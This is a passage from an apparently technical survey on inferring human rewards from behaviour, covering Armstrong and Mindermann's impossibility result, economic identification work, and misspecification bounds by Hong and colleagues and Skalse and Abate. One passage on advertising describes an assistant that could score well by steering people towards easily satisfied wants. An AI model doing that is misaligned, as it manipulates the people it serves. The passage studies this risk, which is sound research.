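Other fields have similar impossibility results, known as no-free-lunch theorems. In machine learning, no algorithm is better than any other on average unless we make assumptions. The usual response is to favour simple explanations, following Occam's razor. The indifferent planner in the table looks contrived because it contains a list of the shopper's trips. Such a list would be enormous for a person's whole life, so one might expect a short description of wants and biases to be the simpler explanation.

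Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favouring simpler explanations would not rule out the indifferent planner, which produces the same behaviour whatever the reward. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. Under this measure, the planner can contain any program that generates the person's policy, however much that program compresses the behaviour, so it does not have to store the behaviour as a list.

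No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns any program that outputs the pair into a program for the policy. A few more instructions turn the shortest program for the policy into a program for any of the degenerate pairs. The greedy pair, for example, needs a rule that gives 1 point to the policy's action and a loop that finds the action with the highest reward. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the policy, so they must be among the simplest pairs that fit.

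"Slightly" depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the intended pair and every other pair needs a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by definition. They call a language c-reasonable if no pair gains more than c in complexity when someone converts it into one of the degenerate pairs or reverses its signs. They can then prove two results for any c-reasonable language:

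- The three degenerate pairs are within c of the simplest compatible pair.
- The complexities of (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ by at most c.

The second result follows because reversing the signs twice restores the original pair, so neither version can be more than c longer than the other.

These proofs are complete, but they leave the choice of c to intuition, and which languages count as reasonable is an old open problem in the theory of complexity. The usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program, so a difference of 10 bits gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. A reasonable-looking language could favour the intended pair over its sign-flipped twin by that much. It could as easily favour the twin, since a program that minimises negated rewards is no longer than one that maximises rewards. Observing more behaviour could not correct the odds, because both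 pairs predict the same actions.

Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem. The indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the greedy planner can avoid checking the reward of every action, which would slow it down, if it can read the code of its reward function. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward also fails, because each degenerate pair has either a very simple planner or a very simple reward. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude these pairs, but an observer could still meet that requirement by using the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in others.

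### The step that remains a conjecture

The argument so far shows that the degenerate pairs are simple, but the pair that people would endorse might be just as simple. Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that Occam's razor would lead an observer away from the endorsed pair requires that pair to be more complex. They conjecture that it is, but only informally, because they know of no formal definition of a "reasonable" pair. Such a definition would mostly solve the problem, since an algorithm could then search for the pair that met it. They give three arguments for the conjecture.

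One reason is that the endorsed pair has to contain a vast amount of detail about bias. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the influence seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The endorsed pair must imply the size of each such effect and how much reward the person loses to it in every state. The degenerate pairs imply nothing so complicated: the indifferent and greedy pairs imply that the person never makes a mistake, and the anti-greedy pair implies that the person loses exactly 1 point at every step. In a short talk, Armstrong summarised the result by saying that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones such as "humans are fully rational".

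This argument doesn't prove enough, because the policy must also reproduce the effects on chocolate and wine and is therefore very complex too. The relevant measure is how much complexity the endorsed pair adds to that of the policy. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might work by calculating what the person wants and then applying their biases. If so, the endorsed pair would be as simple as any other, and the shortest programs for the degenerate pairs would contain it.

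Armstrong and Mindermann next argue that if people who see the same behaviour disagree about which parts of it are mistakes, the policy alone does not determine which parts those are, so the endorsed planner-reward pair must contain extra information about whose judgement it follows. They cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. But the extra information may be small, since picking one of a million equally short decompositions takes only about 20 bits.

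Finally, they point out that thinkers have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule that separates wants from errors. They call this an indication, not a proof.

The same argument does not discredit physics, because physicists can test their theories with new experiments. Any history of the universe could come from laws that do nothing and a starting state that lists every event, yet physicists successfully use simplicity to choose between theories. If they choose a bad theory, a new experiment can show that its prediction fails. An observer with a complete policy already knows what the demonstrator would do in every experiment, so running more of them cannot help the observer decide which of those actions are mistakes.

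If the conjecture is false, Occam's razor may reject the degenerate pairs, but the result about the sign-flipped pair does not depend on the conjecture. At least one fact, whether people tend to move towards what they want or away from it, must come from something other than behaviour and simplicity.

### What people add when they judge one another

People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes. Hardly anyone thinks that a student who misses a deadline was trying to miss it. The theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. They call these normative assumptions because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour.

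The theorem still holds under this reply, but it is less discouraging. If people manage with a limited set of shared assumptions, researchers might find that set and build it into reward inference. But people can agree on assumptions that are wrong, and the cultural differences cited for the conjecture suggest that they share only some of them. The assumptions may also be hard to write down. Armstrong and Mindermann compare them to social skills, which feel simple to people who have them but are very hard to program.

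One could assume that how a person reaches a decision is evidence about what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds one particular pair of cards. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and each comes with a different belief about Bob's hand.

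Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure would see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner. But they would have to know which part of the procedure represented the cards, which is hard in a computer program with unlabelled variables and much harder in a brain. In practice, people would watch what Alice did when she knew Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would probably work, but only because observers already make many assumptions about people.

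The choice of decomposition also determines what counts as manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the product, and infers that they really like it. In one decomposition, the buyers are rational throughout and the advertisement is one of the circumstances that affect what they want. In another, their wants are unchanged and the advertisement has overridden their judgement. Both decompositions fit every purchase. An assistant that assigns even a small probability to the first may expect to score well by steering people towards wants that are easy to satisfy.

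Most researchers make the more modest assumption that the planner belongs to a narrow class. The theorem then doesn't apply, because the class excludes the planner that returns π for every reward. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) takes this approach with language models that make decisions over several rounds. Its planner has parameters for how precisely the model chooses, how much it tends to repeat itself, how often it plans only one step ahead instead of to the end, and how often it lapses. A Bayesian procedure estimates these together with the preferences, so uncertainty about the errors adds to uncertainty about the preferences. An error outside the class would still distort the estimates, as the old notice did. Later sections describe tests of algorithms that learn planners from broader classes.

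### The same problem in economics

Economists had reached similar conclusions. In 1994, John Rust showed that dynamic discrete choice models are in general not identified, meaning that different combinations of preferences, beliefs and discount factor lead to the same behaviour. Counting the unknowns shows why, and Rawat and Rust make a similar count for the general case. With two states and two actions, a policy consists of two probabilities, but it depends on nine unknown numbers: four rewards, four beliefs about where each action leads, and a discount factor.

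Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out exactly what an economist must fix from outside the data to infer the values of actions from behaviour: the discount factor, the distribution of the random influences on choice, and the present and future value of one reference action. Once these are fixed, exactly one set of values for the other actions fits the behaviour. If the economist fixes them differently, another set fits just as well. The paper assumes that people's beliefs about the dynamics are correct, so this ambiguity exists even when people make no mistakes.

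One consequence is that a person who plans ahead is indistinguishable from one who cares only about the present and has different tastes. This is the economists' counterpart of the greedy pair. In Rawat and Rust's formula, the reward r(s,a) = log π(a|s) reproduces any policy perfectly if β = 1, because it rewards each action according to how often the person takes it. They add that if the assumed value of the reference action is wrong, the model can still fit perfectly and then mispredict what people will do when circumstances change.

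Economists usually assume that people's beliefs are correct. Charles Manski objected to this practice in *Measuring Expectations* (2004), arguing that choices may be consistent with many combinations of preferences and expectations, and that economists often have great difficulty defending the expectations they assume. Young people deciding whether to go to college have to estimate what a degree is worth, as labour economists do, and the economists disagree among themselves. Manski thought it "hopelessly optimistic" to suppose that people's expectations are generally close to the truth.

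His clearest example is the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, offers to share a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer an even split, which experimenters had taken as evidence that people value fairness. Manski worked out the best offer for six kinds of proposer, combining two preferences with three beliefs about how likely the responder is to accept. For a sum of $12, the offers are:

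| Belief about the chance of acceptance | Proposer wants the most money | Proposer cares equally about both payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for an even split | $3 | $6 |
| Rises from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for an even split | $6 | $6 |
| Rises from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for an offer of everything | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six offer an even split, but two of those four want only money. An experimenter who assumed that these two held the beliefs in the top row would conclude that they care about fairness.

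Conversely, Manski showed in earlier work on schooling that if young people ignore their own ability when they estimate what a degree would earn them, a researcher who assumes they consider it may conclude that they don't care about earnings.

Manski proposed asking people to state their expectations as probabilities. Surveys had done so since the early 1990s, for events such as losing a job or becoming a victim of crime. In the ultimatum game, the answers would separate the two kinds of proposer in the top and bottom rows, but not in the middle row, where both offer $6. To separate them there, the experimenter would also need a game with different stakes or rules.

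The theorem also applies to measured beliefs, since answering a survey is behaviour. An observer who takes the answers at face value assumes that people know their own beliefs and report them honestly. That assumption is much weaker than assuming that their beliefs are true, and it can be partly tested, for example by checking whether people who report a higher risk of losing their job lose it more often. A failed test is hard to interpret, though, because people might report their beliefs honestly and still be wrong about the risk. Manski allowed that people may have only a vague idea of some probabilities, and suggested letting them give a range. Measured beliefs also do not reveal whether people's planning is biased. Manski assumes throughout his examples that people maximise expected utility given what they believe.

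### Recent attempts to identify beliefs and rewards together

Since then, economists have looked for conditions under which choices alone reveal both beliefs and preferences. The central obstacle is that different combinations of the two can lead to the same choices, as a 10 per cent chance of 3 points and a 20 per cent chance of 1.5 do in the shop example. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) finds the same pattern in a statistical model of choice under uncertainty. The data can determine the expected utility of the options precisely but leave the belief and the utility that produced it largely undetermined, because a change in one can almost cancel a change in the other.

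When the goal is known, only the planner remains to be inferred, but behaviour can still be ambiguous. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) studies people who guess which of two cages a sample came from, so the experimenter can assume that they want to be right. It shows that if people choose without any noise, a continuum of different beliefs fits perfect performance, because a choice reveals only which cage the person thinks is more likely. Some noise makes the beliefs measurable. People who are nearly certain choose more consistently than people who are in doubt, so the frequencies of their choices reveal how strong their beliefs are. The Boltzmann observer, by contrast, uses randomness to explain away errors. Measuring beliefs this way takes plenty of data, and in practice a noisy person with correct beliefs can be hard to recognise.

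If the goal is unknown, the observer needs to see a wider range of choices. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) proves that if people maximise expected utility given what they have learned, the probabilities with which they choose between every possible pair of options determine both their utilities and the distribution of their beliefs. The method is to offer a person a choice between a bet and a sure amount, then vary the sure amount until the person switches. Few observers outside a laboratory could collect such data, and the proof assumes that people plan without bias.

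With ordinary records of behaviour, economists rely on exclusion restrictions, which are assumptions that some factor affects one part of the model and not another. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey, describes two results of this kind:

- An, Hu and Xiao (2021) recover beliefs about the dynamics when people face a deadline, provided that their rewards and beliefs stay the same as it approaches. Without a deadline, they have to assume that people are right about at least one of the factors that matter.
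- Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020) study how McDonald's and Burger King decided how many restaurants to open in the United Kingdom. Their method needs an exclusion restriction and reliable estimates of a firm's beliefs in two situations. They find significant evidence that Burger King's beliefs were biased, and that a model which assumes correct beliefs substantially underestimates the effect of competition.

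The restaurant study shows the same shrinkage outside the laboratory as in the pooled shop data, where a false belief made a real motive look weak. However, the study depends on the exclusion restriction, which the choices cannot fully test.

The most general of the new results come from Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models*. They study people who don't know exactly what each option is worth and can find out more at a cost. Such people begin with a prior belief, which may be wrong, and gather only as much information as seems worthwhile. The probability that they choose option j is then

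P(j) = wⱼ exp(vⱼ/λ) / Σₖ wₖ exp(vₖ/λ)

where vⱼ is the option's real value and λ is the cost of information. The weight wⱼ is the probability of choosing j averaged over all the values that the person thought possible beforehand. With equal weights, this is the Boltzmann model with β = 1/λ. A person who expects F to be closed gives it a low weight and will often miss the fact that it is open. If the prior rules F out strongly enough, the weight is zero and the person never goes there at all, which the ordinary Boltzmann model does not allow.

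Kristensen and Zhu prove that with enough variation in the recorded circumstances, choices determine the payoffs, the cost of information and the prior, but only if people in the same recorded circumstances do not differ in ways the economist cannot see. If they do differ in such ways, the economist can still recover the systematic part of the payoffs, which depends on the recorded circumstances. Recovering the prior also requires assuming that it is not too different from the truth.

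## How large the reward error is when the model of the demonstrator is slightly wrong

No model of how people choose will ever be perfect, so it matters how much a small error in the model changes the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that an observer who is very slightly wrong about the dynamics or the discount factor can be very wrong about the reward. Both results are correct, and they are compatible because they allow different rewards and measure error differently.

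### A bound on the reward error

Hong and colleagues describe the reward by a list of numbers, θ. The demonstrator follows a policy π\*(a|s;θ\*), where θ\* is the true reward. The observer assumes a different policy, π̃(a|s;θ), and picks the value θ̃ that makes the observed actions most likely. The reward error is the squared distance ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖². Hong and colleagues use this distance rather than the harm an assistant would do with the wrong reward, because some new environment can always amplify a small difference between the two rewards. They measure the error in the observer's model of the demonstrator by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the two policies.

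The first result is that a slightly wrong model of the demonstrator can produce a large reward error. For any task with continuous actions, any set of observations and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator whose policy is as close to the model as you like, in every state and for every reward, but for whom the squared reward error is more than half the largest possible. The theorem also requires every observed action to be the demonstrator's single most likely action, so that the error doesn't come from an obviously unlucky sample.

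In the example, the demonstrator picks a number a between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of a^θ(1−a)^(1−θ). Low numbers give the highest reward when θ is near 0, and high numbers do when θ is near 1. The demonstrator follows the Boltzmann model except when θ is below 0.001, where a tiny interval around one number becomes a billion times more attractive. If that number is 1 and the observer sees the demonstrator choose it once, the observer infers that θ is close to 1 when it is actually close to 0.

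The example is less alarming than it looks, because the policies stay close only if the interval is extremely narrow. If the interval is a trillionth wide, the demonstrator chooses an action in it less than once in a thousand choices, although no point outside it is as likely. Hong and colleagues accept that a real bias is unlikely to coincide exactly with the observed actions.

They therefore add an assumption called strong log-concavity. As a function of θ, the log probability of every action must curve downwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c:

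log π(a|s;θ′) ≤ log π(a|s;θ) + ∇log π(a|s;θ)·(θ′ − θ) − (c/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²

Roughly, if an action becomes less appealing as a reward rises, it must not become more appealing again as the reward rises further. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found a simple case where this plausible condition fails. In a three-by-three grid, the value of going up from the centre is the larger of θ and 10 − θ, because two different prizes lie that way. Going up is best when θ is below 4, another move is best between 4 and 6, and going up is best again above 6.

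Under this assumption, they prove that

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[D(π\*‖π̃)]

where the average on the right runs over the states the demonstrator visits, with the reward set to its true value. With plenty of data, the reasoning is short. The true reward can fit the observed choices worse than θ̃ does, but on average only by D or less. Because of the curvature, a reward at distance d from the best-fitting one must fit worse by at least (c/2)d². So (c/2)d² cannot exceed D. This argument needs the curvature only in the observer's model, although Hong and colleagues assume it for both policies.

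The example of the shoppers with the out-of-date notice shows when the bound is useful. Suppose shop F is worth 3 points, but the observer knows only that its value is between 0 and 3. With β = 2, c is about 0.071.

| Shoppers' belief that F is open | Inferred value of F | Divergence D | Squared error | Bound on squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7 | 0.0047 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 2.73 | 7.3 | 77 |

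The bound is close to the real error for the mild false belief, but for the severe one it allows F's value to be off by 8.8 points, when the observer already knew it to within 3. The bound also weakens quickly as the range of possible rewards grows, because a shopper who almost always chooses F reveals very little about how much better F is. If F could be worth 10 points, c would drop to about 6 × 10⁻⁸ and 2/c would rise to 33 million.

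### What the bound implies for false beliefs and short-sightedness

To apply the theorem to particular biases, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence itself. If the demonstrator plans correctly but with the wrong dynamics, then

D ≤ 2|A|R/(1 − γ)² × Δ

Here |A| is the number of actions, R is the largest possible reward and Δ is the largest gap between the believed and real probabilities for any action, summed over outcomes. For a short-sighted demonstrator who uses the discount factor γ\* when the observer assumes γ̃, the bound is

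D ≤ 2|A|R/((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*)) × |γ̃ − γ\*|

With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the constant in the dynamics bound is 80,000. Moving one percentage point of probability from one outcome to another makes Δ = 0.02, so the bound on D is 1,600. But the values of two actions in such a task can differ by at most 200, which keeps D below about 201 whatever the demonstrator believes. The bound is therefore informative only if the demonstrator's beliefs are right to within about an eighth of a percentage point. The factor |A| is unnecessary, since the term that normalises the probabilities cannot change by more than the largest change in Q. Dropping it reduces the constant to 20,000, which raises the limit on the error in beliefs to half a percentage point. The bound for short-sightedness also exceeds the maximum possible D, at 400 when the demonstrator uses a discount factor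 of 0.98 and the observer assumes 0.99.

So these formulas do not help estimate the error for a real person. They do establish that, as long as rewards have a fixed limit R, the policy changes gradually as beliefs change, so the effect of a false belief shrinks to zero as the belief approaches the truth. The factor 1/(1 − γ)² also indicates that long plans are more prone to large errors, since a small mistake about one step can add up over many steps.

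### Tests in grid worlds and a landing game

Hong and colleagues then measured the effect of less contrived biases. They built three small grid worlds, each with a goal worth 3 points, a waypoint worth 1 and some lava to avoid. A demonstrator moves in an unintended direction 30 per cent of the time. The waypoint is often easier to reach than the goal, and its position differs between the worlds. The observer knows everything except the value of the goal.

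Some simulated demonstrators had an illusion of control, meaning they underestimated how often they would slip, and headed for the goal when the waypoint was the safer choice. Others discounted the future too steeply and settled for the waypoint. For both biases, the reward error grew with the policy divergence, but less than proportionally. The policy divergence predicted the reward error better than the size of the false belief did. In one world, the same false belief led to a much larger reward error than in the others, but it also changed the demonstrator's behaviour more.

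The design may have made the observer look more accurate than it was. The observer considered only goal values between 1 and 4, so it could never overestimate the true value by more than 1 point or underestimate it by more than 2. Its errors had to level off as they approached those limits.

They also used Lunar Lander, with the landing pad in three different places. The observer had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observations. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines push the craft sideways, and others had not finished training. Again, small divergences were accompanied by small errors in the inferred position.

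To test this with real people, Hong and colleagues recorded 10 players and trained one policy to imitate them all. The players tended not to allow for gravity, and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers used the imitation policy as the demonstrator and gave the observer a series of models that mixed this policy with a near-optimal one in different proportions. The reward error shrank as the human policy's share of the model grew, and a small error in the model never caused a very large error in the reward.

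This is encouraging, but mixing in the true policy improves every part of the model at once. Researchers who study people usually correct one bias at a time and may correct it wrongly, and the experiment does not show that each correction would help. All the tests also have only one unknown number in the reward, so the observer cannot offset a mistake about one reward with an opposite mistake about another. Skalse and Abate's results depend on such offsetting mistakes being possible.

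### Which mistakes the Boltzmann model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a model of the demonstrator as a function from rewards to policies. The observer assumes the function f, but the demonstrator follows g. The observer sees the policy g(R\*), where R\* is the true reward, and infers a reward R for which f(R) = g(R\*). They call f robust to g if every such R is equivalent to R\*, for any R\*. Robustness also requires that f can produce every policy the demonstrator might follow, and that the observer would infer a reward equivalent to R\* if the demonstrator did follow f.

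The analysis uses two definitions of equivalence between rewards. Under the weaker one, two rewards are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies. Under the stronger one, they must rank all policies in the same order.

By the weaker definition, the Boltzmann model tolerates a wide range of mistakes. The demonstrator only has to meet the condition from the shop example, taking the best action most often, and take every other action sometimes. Suppose F, N and the kiosk are all open and are worth 3, 1 and 0, and a shopper goes to F 50 per cent of the time, to the kiosk 40 per cent and to N 10 per cent. The observer correctly infers that F is best but wrongly ranks the kiosk above N, which matters only if F closes.

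By the stronger definition, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong β, and the assumption of perfect choice tolerates no error. The soft version of the model, which rewards randomness, tolerates only a wrong weight on that randomness. The more generous result doesn't cover this version because it can favour an action that isn't the best. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a traveller who takes a direct train instead of a slightly faster route with several connections, because missing a connection would be a serious setback.

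None of these models tolerates the wrong dynamics or the wrong discount factor, even by the weaker definition. In 2023, Skalse and Abate noted that they had required the optimal policies to match exactly. They wrote that a small mistake about the dynamics would "presumably" lead to similar policies, but left the question for later work. To answer it, they needed a way to measure how different two rewards are.

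### Measuring the distance between rewards

The ordinary distance that Hong and colleagues use can mislead. Doubling every reward changes no decision but can produce a large distance, while two sets of tiny rewards can be very close even if they rank everything in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate use a measure called the STARC distance instead. It takes three steps:

1. Replace each reward function with the smallest one that differs from it only in ways that have no effect on how it ranks policies, apart from scale.
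2. Divide the result by its length, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Take half the ordinary distance between the two results.

For a single choice, the first step subtracts the average reward from each option's reward. The table compares the two measures when the true rewards of F, N and the kiosk are 3, 1 and 0.

| Inferred values of F, N and the kiosk | Ordinary distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
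| 6, 2, 0 (everything doubled) | 3.16 | 0 |
| 1.18, 1, 0 (half the shoppers misinformed about F) | 1.82 | 0.28 |
| 1, 1, 1 (no preference) | 2.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.3, 1, 0 (all the shoppers misinformed about F) | 2.70 | 0.67 |
| 0, 2, 3 (order reversed) | 4.36 | 1 |

Doubling the rewards is a larger error by the ordinary distance than thinking that people prefer N to F. The STARC distance is instead 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. In a large task, two rewards picked at random are usually about 0.7 apart.

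Suppose an assistant replaces one policy with another that scores at least as well under the inferred reward. The loss under the true reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the STARC distance between the two rewards. For some pair of such policies, the loss is also at least another constant times that distance. The worst-case loss is therefore small if and only if the STARC distance is small.

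Skalse and Abate prove that, with this measure, the answer to the 2023 question is no. If the observer has the wrong dynamics or discount factor, even slightly, there is no guarantee for all rewards that the STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards is below 0.5. For some true rewards, the inferred reward is at least about as far from the truth as one that expresses no preference at all.

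### Why tiny errors about the dynamics can have large effects

The proof uses potential shaping, which adds rewards that cancel out, as in the previous section, where the commuter gains 2 points for setting off and loses 10 on finding no bus. When rewards depend only on the state and the action, the added amounts depend on the dynamics T, so they cancel only for someone who believes the dynamics are T.

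To see what a false belief does, suppose the commuter gains 0.2k points for setting off and loses k points on finding no bus. With correct beliefs, the commuter expects the stop to be worth 12 points more than walking for every value of k, so commuters with different k behave identically. Now suppose the commuter thinks the chance of finding no bus is 25 or 21 per cent, when it is actually 20.

| k | Real advantage of the stop | Advantage to a commuter who believes 25% | Advantage to a commuter who believes 21% |
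|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 11.25 | 11.85 |
| 100 | 12 | 6.25 | 10.85 |
| 400 | 12 | −8.75 | 7.85 |
| 2,000 | 12 | −88.75 | −8.15 |

An observer who assumes the commuter's beliefs are correct mistakes the advantage the commuter perceives for the real one. If k is 400 and the commuter believes 25 per cent, the observer concludes that the commuter would rather walk, although the stop is really 12 points better. Any belief error, however small, can reverse the inferred preference if k is large enough. Reducing the error to one percentage point raises the k needed for a reversal from 225 to 1,185, and reducing it to a tenth of a percentage point raises it to about 12,000.

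Skalse and Abate also give an example in which the reward depends on where a step ends. On a slippery floor, a step to the right lands straight to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. For instance, one reward could give 1 for each of these outcomes, and another could give −1 for the straight one and 2 for each diagonal, with all signs reversed for steps to the left. Both rewards average 1 for a step to the right and −1 for a step to the left, so they produce the same behaviour on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left. An observer who wrongly thinks the floor is dry will see steps to the right and infer a reward that favours going right, even if the demonstrator has the second reward.

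If the assumed discount factor is wrong, the error in the value of a trade between present and future points grows with the size of the trade. Gaining 9,500 points now and losing 10,000 at the next step has a net value of zero if γ = 0.95. For a person whose discount factor is 0.94, the same trade is worth 100 points, and a trade ten times as large is worth 1,000.

In a further result that does not involve dynamics, Skalse and Abate show that a small change in the observed policy can correspond to a large STARC distance between rewards under any continuous model, including the Boltzmann model. Suppose F and N are the only two shops. A shopper who picks F on 50.2 per cent of trips very slightly prefers F, and one who picks it on 49.8 per cent very slightly prefers N, but the STARC distance between their rewards is 1, the maximum. Ruling out small rewards would not help, because the two shops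 could be worth 100 and 100.004 points.

This result is less worrying in practice than the one about dynamics. If an assistant confused these two shoppers, they would lose about 0.004 points a trip. The STARC distance is large only because it compares the loss with the gap between the best and worst policies, which is equally small.

### How both results can be true

Potential shaping also explains most of the apparent conflict. When a change in the reward leaves the policy the same, the likelihood is flat in that direction, so c is zero and 2/c is infinite. Hong and colleagues assume that the likelihood is strongly log-concave and that a single reward fits the data best, and each assumption excludes the rewards that Skalse and Abate use in their proofs. Skalse and Abate object to both assumptions and point out that most real problems violate the second. But the assumptions are reasonable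 when the reward has only one or two unknown numbers, as in the grid worlds.

The two results also start from different kinds of small error. Hong and colleagues' main bound requires a small difference in behaviour, while Skalse and Abate require only a small difference in beliefs, which can change behaviour a great deal. With β = 0.1 and k = 400, a commuter with correct beliefs heads for the stop on 77 per cent of mornings, but one who thinks the chance of no bus is 25 per cent does so on only 29 per cent. Because this difference in behaviour is large, Hong and colleagues' bound permits a large reward error too.

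Finally, Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every possible reward, so k has no limit. Hong and colleagues' bound for false dynamics contains R, the largest possible reward, and limiting R also limits k. If an observer could be sure that k was no more than 100, a belief error of one percentage point would reduce the perceived advantage only from 12 to 10.85. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results. In an extreme case from their 2023 paper, only one transition carries any reward, so the discount factor does not affect which policies are best, and a mistake about it may do no harm. But the observer has to be sure that the true reward meets the restriction.

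The practical disagreement is then about how often people's rewards contain large amounts that nearly cancel. A k of 400 is absurd for a bus stop, because it would mean that finding no bus was as bad as losing almost seven hours. But choices that involve rare events with very high stakes have the same structure, and such choices are common. Suppose a cyclist can save 5 minutes by taking a short cut, at the risk of an accident that would be as bad as losing 20,000 minutes. The real risk is 1 in 1,000, so the short cut is worth 5 − 20 = −15 points. The cyclist thinks the risk is 1 in 10,000 and sees a benefit of 5 − 2 = 3 points. An observer who knows the real risk infers that an accident would be only as bad as losing 2,000 minutes. An error of less than a tenth of a percentage point in the cyclist's belief has made the inferred harm ten times too small, and an assistant that used this estimate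 would recommend the short cut.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers demonstrators who are slightly mistaken about their objective, and assumes that a reward close to the true one explains their behaviour. This assumption would exclude the cyclist. Under it, the learned reward works in new environments about as well as that nearby reward does. Skalse and Abate prove that a condition of this kind is necessary. When error is measured by the STARC distance, the Boltzmann model keeps it below a given limit only if the demonstrator acts exactly like a Boltzmann demonstrator whose reward is within that limit of the true one. The cyclist acts like a Boltzmann demonstrator who minds accidents only a tenth as much as the cyclist does.

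When a person has false beliefs, Skalse and Abate's analysis is the better guide to what an observer can guarantee. The observer usually doesn't know how wrong the beliefs are or how much is at stake, and the STARC distance measures what an assistant would lose by relying on the inferred reward. But the analysis covers only the worst case and does not estimate how large the error usually is. Hong and colleagues give a reason to think that better models of people will help when the reward has few unknowns and the stakes are moderate. Their bound cannot be used to check a particular inference, because calculating the divergence requires the true reward and the demonstrator's real policy.

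### Demonstrators who are still learning

The theorems so far assume that the demonstrator's mistakes are permanent, but people often learn as they go. The half-trained pilots in Hong and colleagues' experiments were a simple example. In May 2026, Abdel Sadek and colleagues analysed demonstrators who are still learning. An observer who knows only that the learner's average loss shrinks to zero can be sure of finding the best action, but nothing more.

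A learner who takes the same action every time is enough to prove this limit. That behaviour is perfect if the action is worth 1 point and everything else is worth nothing, but it is also perfect if all the actions are equally good, so an observer can never tell the two cases apart by watching. The observer can still act well by assuming that the learner's last action is best and copying it. With rewards between 0 and 1, this rule loses at most 1 point more in total than the learner does. In a task with many states, the observer copies the last action taken in the current state, and the extra loss is at most 1 point for each state.

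When a learner follows the Boltzmann model with improving estimates, the observer's error comes partly from the learner's mistakes and partly from having seen a limited number of random choices. If the learner's total error grows with the square root of the number of choices, the second source contributes more to the bound. The observer's average error then falls about tenfold, or slightly less, for every hundredfold increase in choices. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this for a single choice made repeatedly and for tasks with many states. They conjecture a similar result for how well the inferred reward reproduces the learner's eventual policy.

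Like the earlier bounds, this guarantee can allow far more than the real error. For the shopper who believes the old notice for 50 trips and then learns the truth, the observer's estimate of each shop's value is off by about 0.09 points after 5,000 trips. The guarantee, at 95 per cent confidence, allows an error of about 5.5 points, of which 1.5 come from the false belief. It is this loose because the formula divides by the probability of the rarest choice, and informed shoppers choose N less than 2 per cent of the time.

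*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) more cautiously infers what the demonstrator believes about the rewards. Its example is a trip to a casino with a friend who is working out which machines pay best, by a method you do not know. Without further information, the friend's choices reveal only their current beliefs about the machines, which may be biased. Someone else can still use those beliefs to play better than the friend does, even if they are not quite right.

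All the positive results for learners require false beliefs to fade with experience, and these fade most slowly when they concern rare, high-stakes events. Over 500 trips on the short cut, the cyclist has a 61 per cent chance of having no accident, in which case nothing would show that the risk was ten times higher than it seemed.

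## Simulated demonstrators whose errors are treated as noise

The theorems in the previous section mostly concern worst cases. To measure how far a bias distorts the inferred reward in ordinary cases, researchers need to know the true reward, so they simulate the demonstrator. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* why using human volunteers would not work. An experimenter cannot assign someone a bias, and real people have a mixture of biases, some still undiscovered. Asking volunteers what they want would not reveal the true reward either, because their answers may also be biased. Experimenters who misidentified the biases would also be wrong about the rewards, and would have no way of noticing.

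### Biases as changes to one equation

An unbiased planner can work out how good each state is by starting with a guess and repeatedly applying the Bellman update:

V(s) ← maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) (r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′))

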